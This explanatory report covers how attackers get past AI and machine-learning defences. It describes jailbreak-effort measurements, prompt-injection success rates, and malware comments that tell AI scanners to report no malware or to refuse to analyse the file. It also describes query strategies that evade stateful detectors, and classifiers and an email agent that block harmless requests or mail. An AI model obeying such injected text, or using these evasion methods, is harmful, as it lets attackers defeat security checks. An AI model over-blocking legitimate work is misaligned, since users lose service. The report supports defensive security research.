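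Anthropic argues that its tests are easier for attackers than real life. The attacker in these tests had many attempts and could often practise on the same scenarios used for scoring. A real attacker usually does not know exactly how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

This is a good argument about an attacker who targets one well-monitored company. It is weaker for attackers who can practise on their own account first, and it does not cover those who don't care which victim they get. Anthropic warns that a single injection on a public web page can reach any assistant that reads it. If 10,000 assistants read the page and 0.2% of them follow the injection, the attacker hijacks 20 without trying any victim twice. In that case, k is the number of people who visit the page, and no victim sees a series of failed attempts.

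### Hours of expert work

The number of attempts doesn't fully measure an attacker's effort, because one attempt may take a program less than a second or take a person a day of preparation. Some testers therefore measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests. This measure suits such jailbreaks well because the attacker can reuse them. If finding one takes seven hours and the attacker uses it for 100 requests, the search time averages about four minutes per request.

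The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares how hard it was to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about misusing biology, one of the most heavily protected subjects. An expert broke the first system's protections in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, and it then complied with 98% of requests. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new, complex attack, but it then complied with almost as many requests (89%).

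The institute links the progress to several new measures, including better safety training, faster repair of known jailbreaks and real-time monitoring of conversations, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. When a separate monitor is in place, an attacker has to get the main model to answer without the monitor detecting that the exchange is harmful.

Two such layers can multiply the attacker's work. If one attempt in ten gets past the model and one in ten gets past the monitor, only one in a hundred gets past both, provided the two fail independently. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt and solve the two problems separately. They would then need on average about 20 attempts, ten for each layer, instead of 100. The institute also warns that a monitor weaker than the main model may miss things the main model understands, such as a conversation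 in an unusual language or code.

The 40-fold increase compares only two systems in one subject, so it does not mean that jailbreaks in general have become 40 times harder. The institute found much less progress elsewhere, as these examples from its tests show:

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the system | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Subject of the request, same model | 10 minutes (not biology) | 5 hours (biology) |
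| Access to the model | 20 minutes (published for download) | 5 hours (available only as a service) |

Models that anyone can download are hard to protect because a user can train the refusals out of them and switch off any monitor, and the developer can't repair copies that users already have. For other models, the institute attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much work the developer put into defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the models in a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

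The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Its experts were more skilled than most attackers, and it expects a novice would need far longer to develop a comparable attack. But a novice could instead copy a published jailbreak, as the institute's expert did with the first system.

Developers have continued to strengthen these defences in 2026. OpenAI's *path to astra* says the company has improved its protection against cyber misuse with each launch since February. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak in the company's most severe category. Anthropic achieved this partly by setting its classifiers to block some harmless requests as well. They trigger on fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did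 at launch, but still more readily than Opus 5's. Part of the added difficulty for attackers therefore comes from restrictions that also block legitimate users, such as security researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's.

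## What does a passed or failed test prove?

A failed test proves that at least one attack works, while a passed test proves only that the attacks in the test did not. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this an asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, because an attacker needs one way past a defence, while its developer has to show that no way exists. Few developers can show that, so how much a passed test tells us depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

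### How image classifiers passed their tests

Researchers learned this from image classifiers before most of today's guards existed. Developers reported good results for many defences against pictures slightly altered to fool a classifier, but other researchers soon broke the defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports, citing Carlini and Wagner (2017), that hardly any developers at that time tested a new defence with attacks designed for it. Most used fixed and fairly weak attacks.

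By 2018, about a third of developers tested adaptively. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences stalled the standard attack by making the gradient it follows useless. But pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and the attacker needed another way to find them.

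Some of the defences cleaned up each picture before classifying it, using a step g that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned picture g(x) looks almost the same as the original x, the attacker can run the real defence forwards and then pretend, when calculating the gradient, that g changed nothing:

∇ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker alters a picture step by step to fool the classifier. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Other defences altered the picture at random every time, which made any single gradient misleading. The attacker counters these defences by averaging the gradient over many random alterations.

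With these methods, the researchers fully broke six of the seven defences. Used on their own, those six labelled between 0% and 9% of the altered pictures correctly. The seventh labelled 55% correctly. The other two of the nine defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. One of them, which generates new attacks against the model throughout its training, labelled 47% of the pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its developers' claims.

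They also listed signs that a test is too weak. An attacker who can change a picture without limit could replace it entirely, so the success rate should reach 100%. A lower figure means the attack is faulty. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't, because they can ignore the extra information. Developers of guards can run similar checks, starting with whether the attack works without a guard. AgentDojo's static attack fails that check because it never succeeded against an unguarded GPT-5 Mini.

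By 2020, nearly all developers of image defences tested them adaptively, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen recent defences they picked from leading conferences. Many developers had reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence without adjusting it. Others had given the attack a poor measure of progress, so even a perfect search might not have found a picture that fooled the classifier. The team's successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used only well-known techniques. The developers of twelve defences accepted the result, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

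The search program that Nasr and colleagues used on guards for language models rewrote its own attacks, although the researchers still chose the method to suit each guard. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, now looks too strong.

### What a test report should state

A buyer therefore learns little from the word "adaptive" unless the report also describes the attacker. The table lists six details a report should include, each with an example from earlier tests of how it can affect the result.

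| The report should state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knew | The search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing its design and in 95% after reading its paper and code |
| How many queries the attacker had | Against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, but 200 attempts broke 78.6% of scenarios |
| What feedback the attacker got | Copying a simple model took 41 queries with scores and 827 with labels only |
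| What counted as success | To beat StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model produce a set phrase |
| How much harmless material the defence blocked | PIGuard stopped more attacks than the other filters, but the assistant completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74% |
| Whether a person checked the successes | In the 2020 malware contest, an apparent winner had submitted files that crashed |

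The number of queries is only a rough measure of effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) draws on the submission records of the four teams with perfect scores in the 2021 phishing contest. The winning team of two people used only 320 queries but made its last submission on day 42, partly because it was waiting to see how its rivals did. The contestant in third place worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, which a program probably sent with little human effort. The winners' attack used the fewest queries but probably took the most skilled work.

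Claims about attacks need the same details as claims about defences. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers usually show a new gradient attack beating older ones, but with different settings and numbers of calls to the model. A developer who tests only with the supposedly strongest attack may therefore have chosen a weaker one.

Commercial reports often leave out the most useful numbers, which are the rates at which attacks succeed. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) by over 400 outside testers for the original GPT-5. These figures measure the testers' effort but not how often they succeeded. Google's document for Gemini 3 reported improvements over earlier models without absolute success rates, so a reader can't tell whether attacks had become rare or merely less common.

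### What zero successes can prove

When every attack in a test fails, the formula for repeated attempts shows how high the true success rate could still be. With n independent attempts, the probability that all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a test with no successes would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

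In Anthropic's browsing test of Claude Opus 5 with safeguards, the attacker broke none of 129 scenarios. The upper bound on the attacker's success rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%, so an attacker might still break one in 43 similar scenarios within ten attempts. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so the total of up to 1,290 attempts does not justify a tighter bound of 0.2%.

A public challenge in 2026 involved many more attempts. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an AI assistant an email address and inviting Hacker News readers to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a 15-line prompt telling it to protect the file and not to obey commands in emails. Within three days, it had received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about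 language models, reported in June that 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and nobody had obtained the secret.

If none of 6,000 attempts caused a leak, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the leak rate at 3/6,000, or 0.05%. That is still up to five leaks in 10,000 malicious emails. To support a claim of one in a million, the organiser would have needed three million attempts without a leak.

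The bound also assumes that the attempts were independent, and many were not. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each person counts as a single attempt, the bound rises to 0.15%. Irarrázaval added that most people tried a single email and did not build on the assistant's replies. He thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

The assistant was also unusually suspicious. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. It treated a message congratulating it on the challenge's popularity as a possible attempt to win its trust. An assistant in ordinary use may receive one malicious email among hundreds of genuine ones, so it would not have repeated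 attacks to put it on guard, and its owner would not want it to skip so much mail.

The email challenge's upper bound of 0.05% is weak evidence of how the same model would perform against other attackers or on other tasks. In Anthropic's computer-use test, single attempts against that model succeeded 17.8% of the time, more than 300 times the bound. Both results can be correct, because the computer-use test used an attacker that Anthropic and Gray Swan had built to find weaknesses, and the assistant was doing different work.

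Irarrázaval concluded that simple instructions had been enough to protect the secret. But he did not run the challenge without them, so the model might have protected it anyway. Willison considers the result a sign that developers have made injections much harder, but he still would not deploy an assistant where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Do most AI-based defences fail?

The calculation also works in reverse. If researchers draw n defences at random and break them all, they can be 95% confident that they could break at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of all such defences. That fraction is 78% for the twelve guards that Nasr and colleagues beat and 79% for the thirteen image defences. A dozen breaks would be strong evidence that most defences fail if the researchers had drawn the dozen at random.

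The studies did not choose their defences at random. Tramèr and colleagues required acceptance at a leading conference and chose defences that illustrated different ideas. They reported on every defence they initially chose, so they did not hide any they failed to break. Athalye and colleagues left out three defences from the same conference as those they tested. Two came with mathematical proofs of security, and the third claimed only to resist attackers who can't see inside the model. Even if all three had held, seven of the twelve defences would still have failed, one of them only partly. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, but they left out designs such as CaMeL, which they thought most likely to survive.

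Researchers also tend to attack what they can obtain. The developers of all thirteen image defences had published their code or supplied it on request, which few security vendors do. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems. About 63% tested on images, while 5%, or roughly four papers, tested malware, phishing or intrusion detectors. Much of the evidence about "most" defences therefore comes from ones that few companies use to protect their networks.

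Unpublished failures to break a defence are hard to count. Of the 88 papers, 72% focused on attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues praised two papers for including attacks that did not work, which suggests that reporting them is unusual. A researcher who spends a month failing to break a defence has little to publish, because a better attacker may still succeed. Companies have the opposite incentive and tend to publicise the tests their products pass. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to correct for it.

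The answer also depends on what counts as a broken defence. Tramèr and colleagues set out to show that each defence was weaker than its developers had claimed, which does not require every attack to succeed. They still found that most of the thirteen defences gave no extra protection. For a deployed product, the harm a bypass can do matters more than whether one exists. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is still useful, but a single bypass of an assistant that can send money may ruin its owner.

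Most of the published defences that skilled researchers chose to attack were much weaker than their developers' tests had suggested. These results are less informative about how many commercial products would fail, particularly those that combine several defences.

### Do real attackers behave like researchers?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers assume attackers have far more knowledge, access and patience than real ones do. Their argument has some credibility because two of them, Hyrum Anderson and Fabio Pierazzi, had published attacks on malware detectors. Others work at Meta and the security company Norton.

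According to one description, Facebook's spam defence first checks whether a program is sending the request, then whether the account is genuine, and then whether it behaves like an ordinary user. A model examines the content of the post only after these checks, and this last step is the one most researchers attack. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught them. Facebook may also respond differently to the same post on different occasions, by removing it, banning the account or waiting to see what happens. This makes it much harder to use each response to improve the next attempt.

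They also searched for sophisticated attacks in the records of a commercial phishing detector. During July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the model. The attackers had mostly blurred or cropped logos, changed how the company's name looked, or left the name out. These tricks are decades old and require no knowledge of the model.

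However, this sample contains only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. A page that fooled it completely would have received a confident "harmless" verdict and never reached an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues also accept that they can't prove how an attacker produced any given page.

Incident records have a similar gap, since they include only attacks that someone noticed. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" returned two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of people who work with machine learning, also found fewer incidents involving attacks on models than ordinary security incidents. The low numbers are evidence that these attacks were uncommon, but they may also be low because successful bypasses often go unnoticed.

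For network intrusion detectors, the objection is stronger. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real intruders can't see a deployed model's gradients and that these systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. It describes simple changes to traffic, made without knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack.

Defenders of worst-case testing reply with Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a company should not rely on attackers' ignorance. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this argument and agree that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future. In their phishing example, an attacker without inside knowledge could get feedback from a system closed to outsiders, but only slowly. The attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own phishing page and wait for the product to block it.

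At least one group of attackers has built a much faster way to test malware. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes the group's private lab for testing against endpoint detection and response products, which watch individual computers for signs of an attack. The attackers' tool generated custom Windows programs and had nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 kinds of evasion. Among its customer cases from the year to June 2026, Sophos, the security firm that found the lab, confirmed 34 that involved malicious uses of AI. It added four from other investigations, including one where an attacker used an AI coding tool to help evade detection. So patient testing does happen outside research, though these cases don't show how common it is.

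The objection also concerns the method more than the outcome. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests, in reply to Apruzzese and colleagues, that an attacker who can't compute gradients can still make random changes and keep the best ones. Xu and colleagues used much the same method to get every PDF past both detectors they tested. Many real attackers may avoid gradients because easier tricks work. The head of AI at Sophos made a similar point in 2022, asking why defenders should prioritise this kind of attack when so many more common ones already got through.

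Laboratory results are most likely to apply to real attacks when attackers can buy the product or open an account and practise in private, as they can with antivirus software and public chatbots. The analysts who bypassed Cylance's antivirus product worked this way. The results apply less well to network detectors that don't tell intruders whether they have been detected, and to platforms like Facebook, where attackers have to get past several checks without knowing which one stopped them.

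### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Some malware authors have already begun to target language models that analyse suspicious files, by adding text to the files that can act as a prompt injection. The earliest case described in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) is FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author put a comment at the top telling AI tools that the script only generates prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs.

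Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described a half-finished malware sample containing a message that told AI tools to forget their instructions and report that they had found no malware. The message failed against both OpenAI models the researchers tried. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the sample. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, lists it as an incident but notes that the message did not work on the models tested. Counting every catalogue entry as a success would therefore overstate how many real attacks succeeded.

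Later attempts came from more serious attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* covers malware that the research group SentinelLabs linked to North Korea with high confidence. The malware contained 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, memory errors and other faults, apparently meant to make an AI tool stop its analysis. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine in 2026. A comment in the script contains a request for help building a nuclear weapon, meant to make an AI scanner refuse and stop reading before it reaches the malicious code. A company can counter both tricks by having a person check any file that its AI tool doesn't finish analysing, though attackers could then use such files to waste analysts' time.

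Fetterman, of Cisco's Talos security group, counted 84 samples of this kind, from four malware families, between January 2025 and July 2026. In his tests, the best techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. That is far below the rates above 90% that Nasr and colleagues achieved against most guards, but few of the malware writers seem to have adapted their text to a particular defence. At least four different actors copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word into nine other scripts, which is in effect a static attack.

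Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) measured how much such comments help. After finding real examples on its hosting service, the company added similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and tested seven language models on them. On the most easily misled model, as few as 20 comments lowered the detection rate from 90% to 67%. With more than 1,000 comments, some models flagged the repetition as suspicious, and their detection rates partly recovered. Comments worked best when they made up less than 1% of the file, where average detection fell to 53%. However, a file with such a small share of comments is likely to be large, and size alone made detection much harder. The models caught only 12% to 18% of files over 3 MB, with or without comments. An attacker could exploit this by burying malicious code in ordinary software libraries, a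 crude trick of the kind Apruzzese and colleagues expected.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect these injections because the text has to be readable for the model to obey it. This is true of FRUITSHELL's comment, which a simple signature would match. Detection is less certain when an attacker rewrites the text each time, since many of the injections that got past the filters Nasr and colleagues tested were readable and looked like routine office notes.

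## Can the defender detect the probing and make it costly?

A defender can often detect probing, and can make it several hundred times as costly by penalising failed attempts. But attackers can change their probing so that fewer attempts fail, and published methods for detecting it have performed poorly against attackers who adapted to them.

In most of the tests described so far, attackers faced no penalty for failed attempts, but a real service can record the queries it receives and suspend users who repeatedly trigger the detector.

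### The price of a search

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should not measure an attack only by its total number of queries. A query that the detector labels harmless costs the attacker very little, while a flagged query may cost them their account. They propose this formula:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

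Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the base cost per query, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the penalty per flagged query.

They applied this distinction to attacks on an image classifier that returned only labels. The attacker wanted the classifier to mislabel a slightly altered photograph, so the researchers counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the original label. An attack called HopSkipJump typically took 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. If each query costs $0.001 and flags carry no penalty, the search costs $1.75. A penalty of $1 per flag raises that to about $955.

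In every attack measured, at least half of the queries were flagged, and the share reached as high as 84%. This is because such attacks keep testing points close to the boundary between the two labels, and about half of those points fall on the side that gets flagged.

### Attacks that draw fewer flags

An attacker can avoid many flags by approaching the boundary from the harmless side. Suppose the boundary could be at any of 1,024 positions between a harmless picture and the one the attacker wants to disguise. Repeated halving finds it in ten queries, about five of which are flagged. If the attacker starts at the harmless end and moves one position at a time, they need about 512 queries on average but draw only one flag. They can also move 32 positions at a time until the first flag, then go back one step and continue one position at a time. That takes about 32 queries and draws two flags.

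Which search is cheapest depends on the penalty for each flag. At the prices above, single steps cost $1.51, the two-stage search costs $2.03 and halving costs $5.01. If a flag cost only one cent, single steps would be the most expensive at 52 cents, compared with five or six cents for the others.

With searches like these, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for an old, inefficient attack that still drew 686 flags afterwards. The table applies the same invented prices to two other attacks. The figures for the redesigned versions are estimates based on the reported ratios. The two attacks also had different limits on how much they could change a picture.

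| Attack | Queries | Flagged | Cost without penalty | Cost with $1 per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | $1.75 | $955 |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 1.1 million | about 611 | about $1,134 | about $1,745 |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | $0.33 | $244 |
| RayS, redesigned | about 390 | about 103 | $0.39 | $103 |

The redesign more than halves the cost of RayS but makes HopSkipJump nearly twice as expensive. It would save money on HopSkipJump only if each flag cost more than about $3.30, or 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. The researchers guessed, from rules that Meta and X published in 2023, that a flag costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary upload, so it is unclear whether the redesigned HopSkipJump would save money on those platforms.

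They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of explicit pictures. The original version took 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, and the redesigned one took 311, 79 of which were flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so under that rule an attacker would need about 25 accounts for the original version and 12 for the redesigned one. In the test, the attacker risked no accounts, because the detector's customers are expected to send it explicit pictures. A company that sells such a detector, or a service that scans suspicious files, can hardly punish customers for flagged queries.

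*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the redesigned attacks are still far from stealthy, because even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender, who can then slow the sender down, block them or have a person investigate. This is convincing if the flags all come from one account, but if they come from dozens of accounts on a service that already produces 10,000 false alarms a day, the defender first has to notice that the flags are related.

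### When ordinary queries also cost something

The redesigned attacks give almost no weight to how many ordinary queries they make. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) shows that this can badly backfire when a platform limits daily posts. X allows 2,400 posts a day per account, and the paper assumes it suspends an account after ten violations. A redesigned HopSkipJump can make around a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, but the ordinary queries would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account whenever one reached its daily limit. An attacker willing to wait could instead spread the million posts over ten accounts and finish in about six weeks.

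Their own attack accounts for the costs of both flagged and ordinary queries. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an ordinary one, the attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the harmless end of the remaining range. When c is 1, this is ordinary halving. When c is 9, the attacker tests a tenth of the way along, so most queries come back unflagged. When c is 1,000, halving costs about 2.5 times as much as this search.

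The attacker also has to work out which direction to move in, normally by testing random points around the boundary. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of these tests into the harmless region, so that fewer are flagged, and give the rare flagged ones more weight when calculating the direction. The ICLR 2026 version of *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* reports that the method lowered total costs and, in some settings, let the attacker succeed with changes up to 40% smaller. All these experiments used image classifiers, and the attacker needs at least a rough idea of what a flag costs.

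### Recognising a search in progress

Penalties for flagged queries do nothing about the unflagged ones, which also help the attacker's search. Stateful detection addresses this by comparing each query with earlier ones. Most searches involve long series of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom send.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built such a detector for an image classifier. It stores each user's recent queries. A neural network, E, turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, and its training makes the lists similar for pictures that look alike, such as a photograph and a slightly rotated copy. When a new query x arrives, the detector finds the k stored queries most similar to it and calculates the average distance:

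d(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

If d(x) is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the operator closes the account. The operator can wait for a random number of further queries before closing it, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detection. The researchers set k to 50 and set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of harmless training pictures.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the other took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries. Since the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, it flagged each new account almost as early as possible. If an account costs a dollar, the first attack costs $288 per picture.

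Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector. They shifted, rotated or brightened each picture before sending it, so that successive queries looked less alike but the classifier would probably give the same label. They also trained a neural network to make such changes. All the versions they tried of the more query-intensive attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average. Larger changes made the answers less reliable, so the attacker needed more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch them.

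The researchers measured the false alarm rate of 0.1% on a random stream of unrelated pictures, so it could be higher for customers whose pictures resemble each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a customer who sends stills from a security camera produces a long series of similar queries, just as an attacker does. It also describes an alternative that looks for accounts whose queries often leave the classifier undecided between two labels, as queries near the boundary do. But by the time an account has sent many of these, the attacker is probably close to a bypass.

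Closing accounts also achieves little if new ones are cheap. Blacklight, another defence for image classifiers, therefore compares each query with earlier ones from all users. It rounds the pixel values, calculates short codes from many stretches of pixels and keeps 50 of them as the image's fingerprint. If the fingerprint is too similar to a stored one, Blacklight refuses to classify the image. The operator deletes the stored fingerprints about once a day. Blacklight's developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

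*MalProtect* (2023) applies the same idea to malware detection. It also pools all users' queries, because an attacker can open many accounts. But it drops only the oldest queries when the store is full, so waiting for a reset doesn't help. Similar defences exist against people who copy a model by querying it, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Pooling could make two honest users who upload the same popular picture look like one attacker.

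### How attackers got past stateful detection

Every rejection gives the attacker information about how similar two queries can be before the defence rejects one. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used this information to defeat four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner.

Their attacker first finds the smallest difference between queries that the defence usually accepts, by trying larger and smaller differences and halving the range each time. The attacker then runs a standard attack, keeping its queries at least that far apart and replacing any rejected query with another random candidate. The attacker can do all this without knowing which defence is running. The attacker can also find out whether the defence pools its users' queries, by sending a picture from one account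 until the defence rejects it and then sending it from another account.

The table shows results for three of the defences, each based on 100 inputs. PIHA is an image defence similar to Blacklight, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. The last column gives the average number of queries that the attack in the previous column used when it succeeded.

| Defence | Protected model | Best unmodified attack succeeds | Best adaptive attack succeeds | Queries |
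|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | ImageNet classifier | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| PIHA | ImageNet classifier | 28% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware classifier | 91% | 100% | 615 |

The malware defence was already weak, since one unmodified attack got past it 91% of the time. The malware result is also less realistic than the image results, because the attack changed a grid of numbers that represented the program's code, and the altered program might not run.

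Feng and colleagues also changed the defences' settings, but their attacks still had high success rates. They estimate that the extra queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18 at online services' prices, though this covers only the base cost in the formula. Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA reject suspicious queries but impose no other penalty, so the attacker can learn from rejections cheaply. If every rejection also counted towards a ban, the attacker would need more accounts, but the customer with the security camera would need more too.

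### Misleading the attacker

Since attackers learn from a defence's answers, a defender can also try to make those answers less useful. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) does this by altering the scores that an image classifier reports, without changing its labels. An attacker who sees scores usually tries to reduce the margin, which is the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label. When the margin falls below zero, the label changes.

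An earlier defence called AAA falsifies the margin in a regular way. In its linear version, the reported margin mostly rises when the true one falls, so an attacker who keeps making the reported margin smaller goes in the wrong direction. But an attacker who realises this can look for a larger reported margin instead.

Dashed Line Defense tries to mislead attackers whichever way they search. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. If L is the true margin and B is the start of its interval, the classifier reports one of two values:

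high = B + hτ + (1 − h)(L − B)

low = B + hτ − h(L − B)

The constant h is between 0 and 1. Narrow strips within each interval alternate between the two formulas. With τ at 6 and h at 0.3, when the true margin falls from 8 to 7, the first formula's output falls from 9.2 to 8.5, while the second's rises from 7.2 to 7.5. The attacker doesn't know which formula produced a given number, so they can't tell whether a change helped.

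Fu and colleagues did test their defence against attackers who expected misleading scores. They used one strong attack in its standard form and with three changes of tactic, such as reversing direction when progress stopped or sometimes accepting an input that looked worse. The table shows how many of 1,000 pictures one of their three classifiers still labelled correctly after up to 2,500 queries per picture.

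| Defence | Standard attack | Most successful of the four tactics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise added to the picture | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, later version | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

On the other two classifiers, the worst results for Dashed Line Defense were 66.3% and 81.4%. It clearly held up better than AAA, but its developers chose the four tactics used against it, all of which were variations on a single attack.

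An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the labels, as HopSkipJump does. The researchers acknowledge that Dashed Line Defense makes no difference to such attacks. A service whose users don't need scores could therefore withhold them and get at least as much protection. The defence is more useful where users need scores and can tolerate an error of up to τ in the reported margin.

With network detectors, however, an intruder may see neither scores nor labels. Some attacks instead learn from side effects such as response time. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini had developed this kind of attack themselves, and their 2025 paper, *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, proposes a defence called Adaptive Feature Poisoning to stop it. The defence monitors the side effects for sudden changes. When it finds one, it adds random noise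 to unusual traffic features before they reach the detector, with more noise for more unusual features. For example, it might record a 600-byte packet as 603 bytes.

The detector caught fewer malicious connections with the defence than without it, although the paper reports large gains in accuracy against three attacks. The share caught fell from 18% to 3% for the attack based on side effects, from 95% to 42% for inputs prepared on a substitute model, and from 10% to 1% for an attack that searched for the decision boundary. Accuracy rose because the detector raised fewer false alarms. In the first test, accuracy reached 89.06%, exactly the share of harmless connections in the data, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been equally accurate.

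Ennaji and colleagues also did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could repeat each measurement and average out much of the noise. The published results therefore give little reason to expect Adaptive Feature Poisoning to stop an intruder, and suggest it may help one.

### Rate limits, bans and identity checks

Rate limits and bans are simpler, and they work better together than separately. A limit of 2,400 queries a day would barely hinder HopSkipJump, which needs only 1,752. A ban after ten flags, however, would stop a single account after about 20 queries. The redesigned version draws about a third fewer flags, but at that limit one account would take about 470 days to send its 1.1 million queries.

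An attacker with enough accounts can get round both measures. At ten flags per account, the original attack would use up 96 accounts and finish within a day. The redesigned attack would use up only 62, but would take about eight days with all of them working in parallel.

The price of an account largely determines how well these measures work. Feng and colleagues consider it minimal, while Chen and colleagues assume that the operator can raise it by charging a fee or asking for a credit card or phone number. At ten cents each, 96 accounts cost $9.60. If a stricter identity check raises the price to $20, they cost $1,920. That would put off an attacker who wants to post one forbidden picture, but probably not one who expects to reuse the bypass against thousands of victims. Attackers can also buy existing accounts, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, so a check that applies only at registration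 may not raise the price much.

All these measures affect honest users too. If a detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, someone who uploads 1,000 harmless pictures can expect about ten flags, enough for a ban under the rule above. The operator can allow more flags before a ban, but this gives every attacker's account more attempts. Identity checks also turn away people who have good reasons to remain anonymous.

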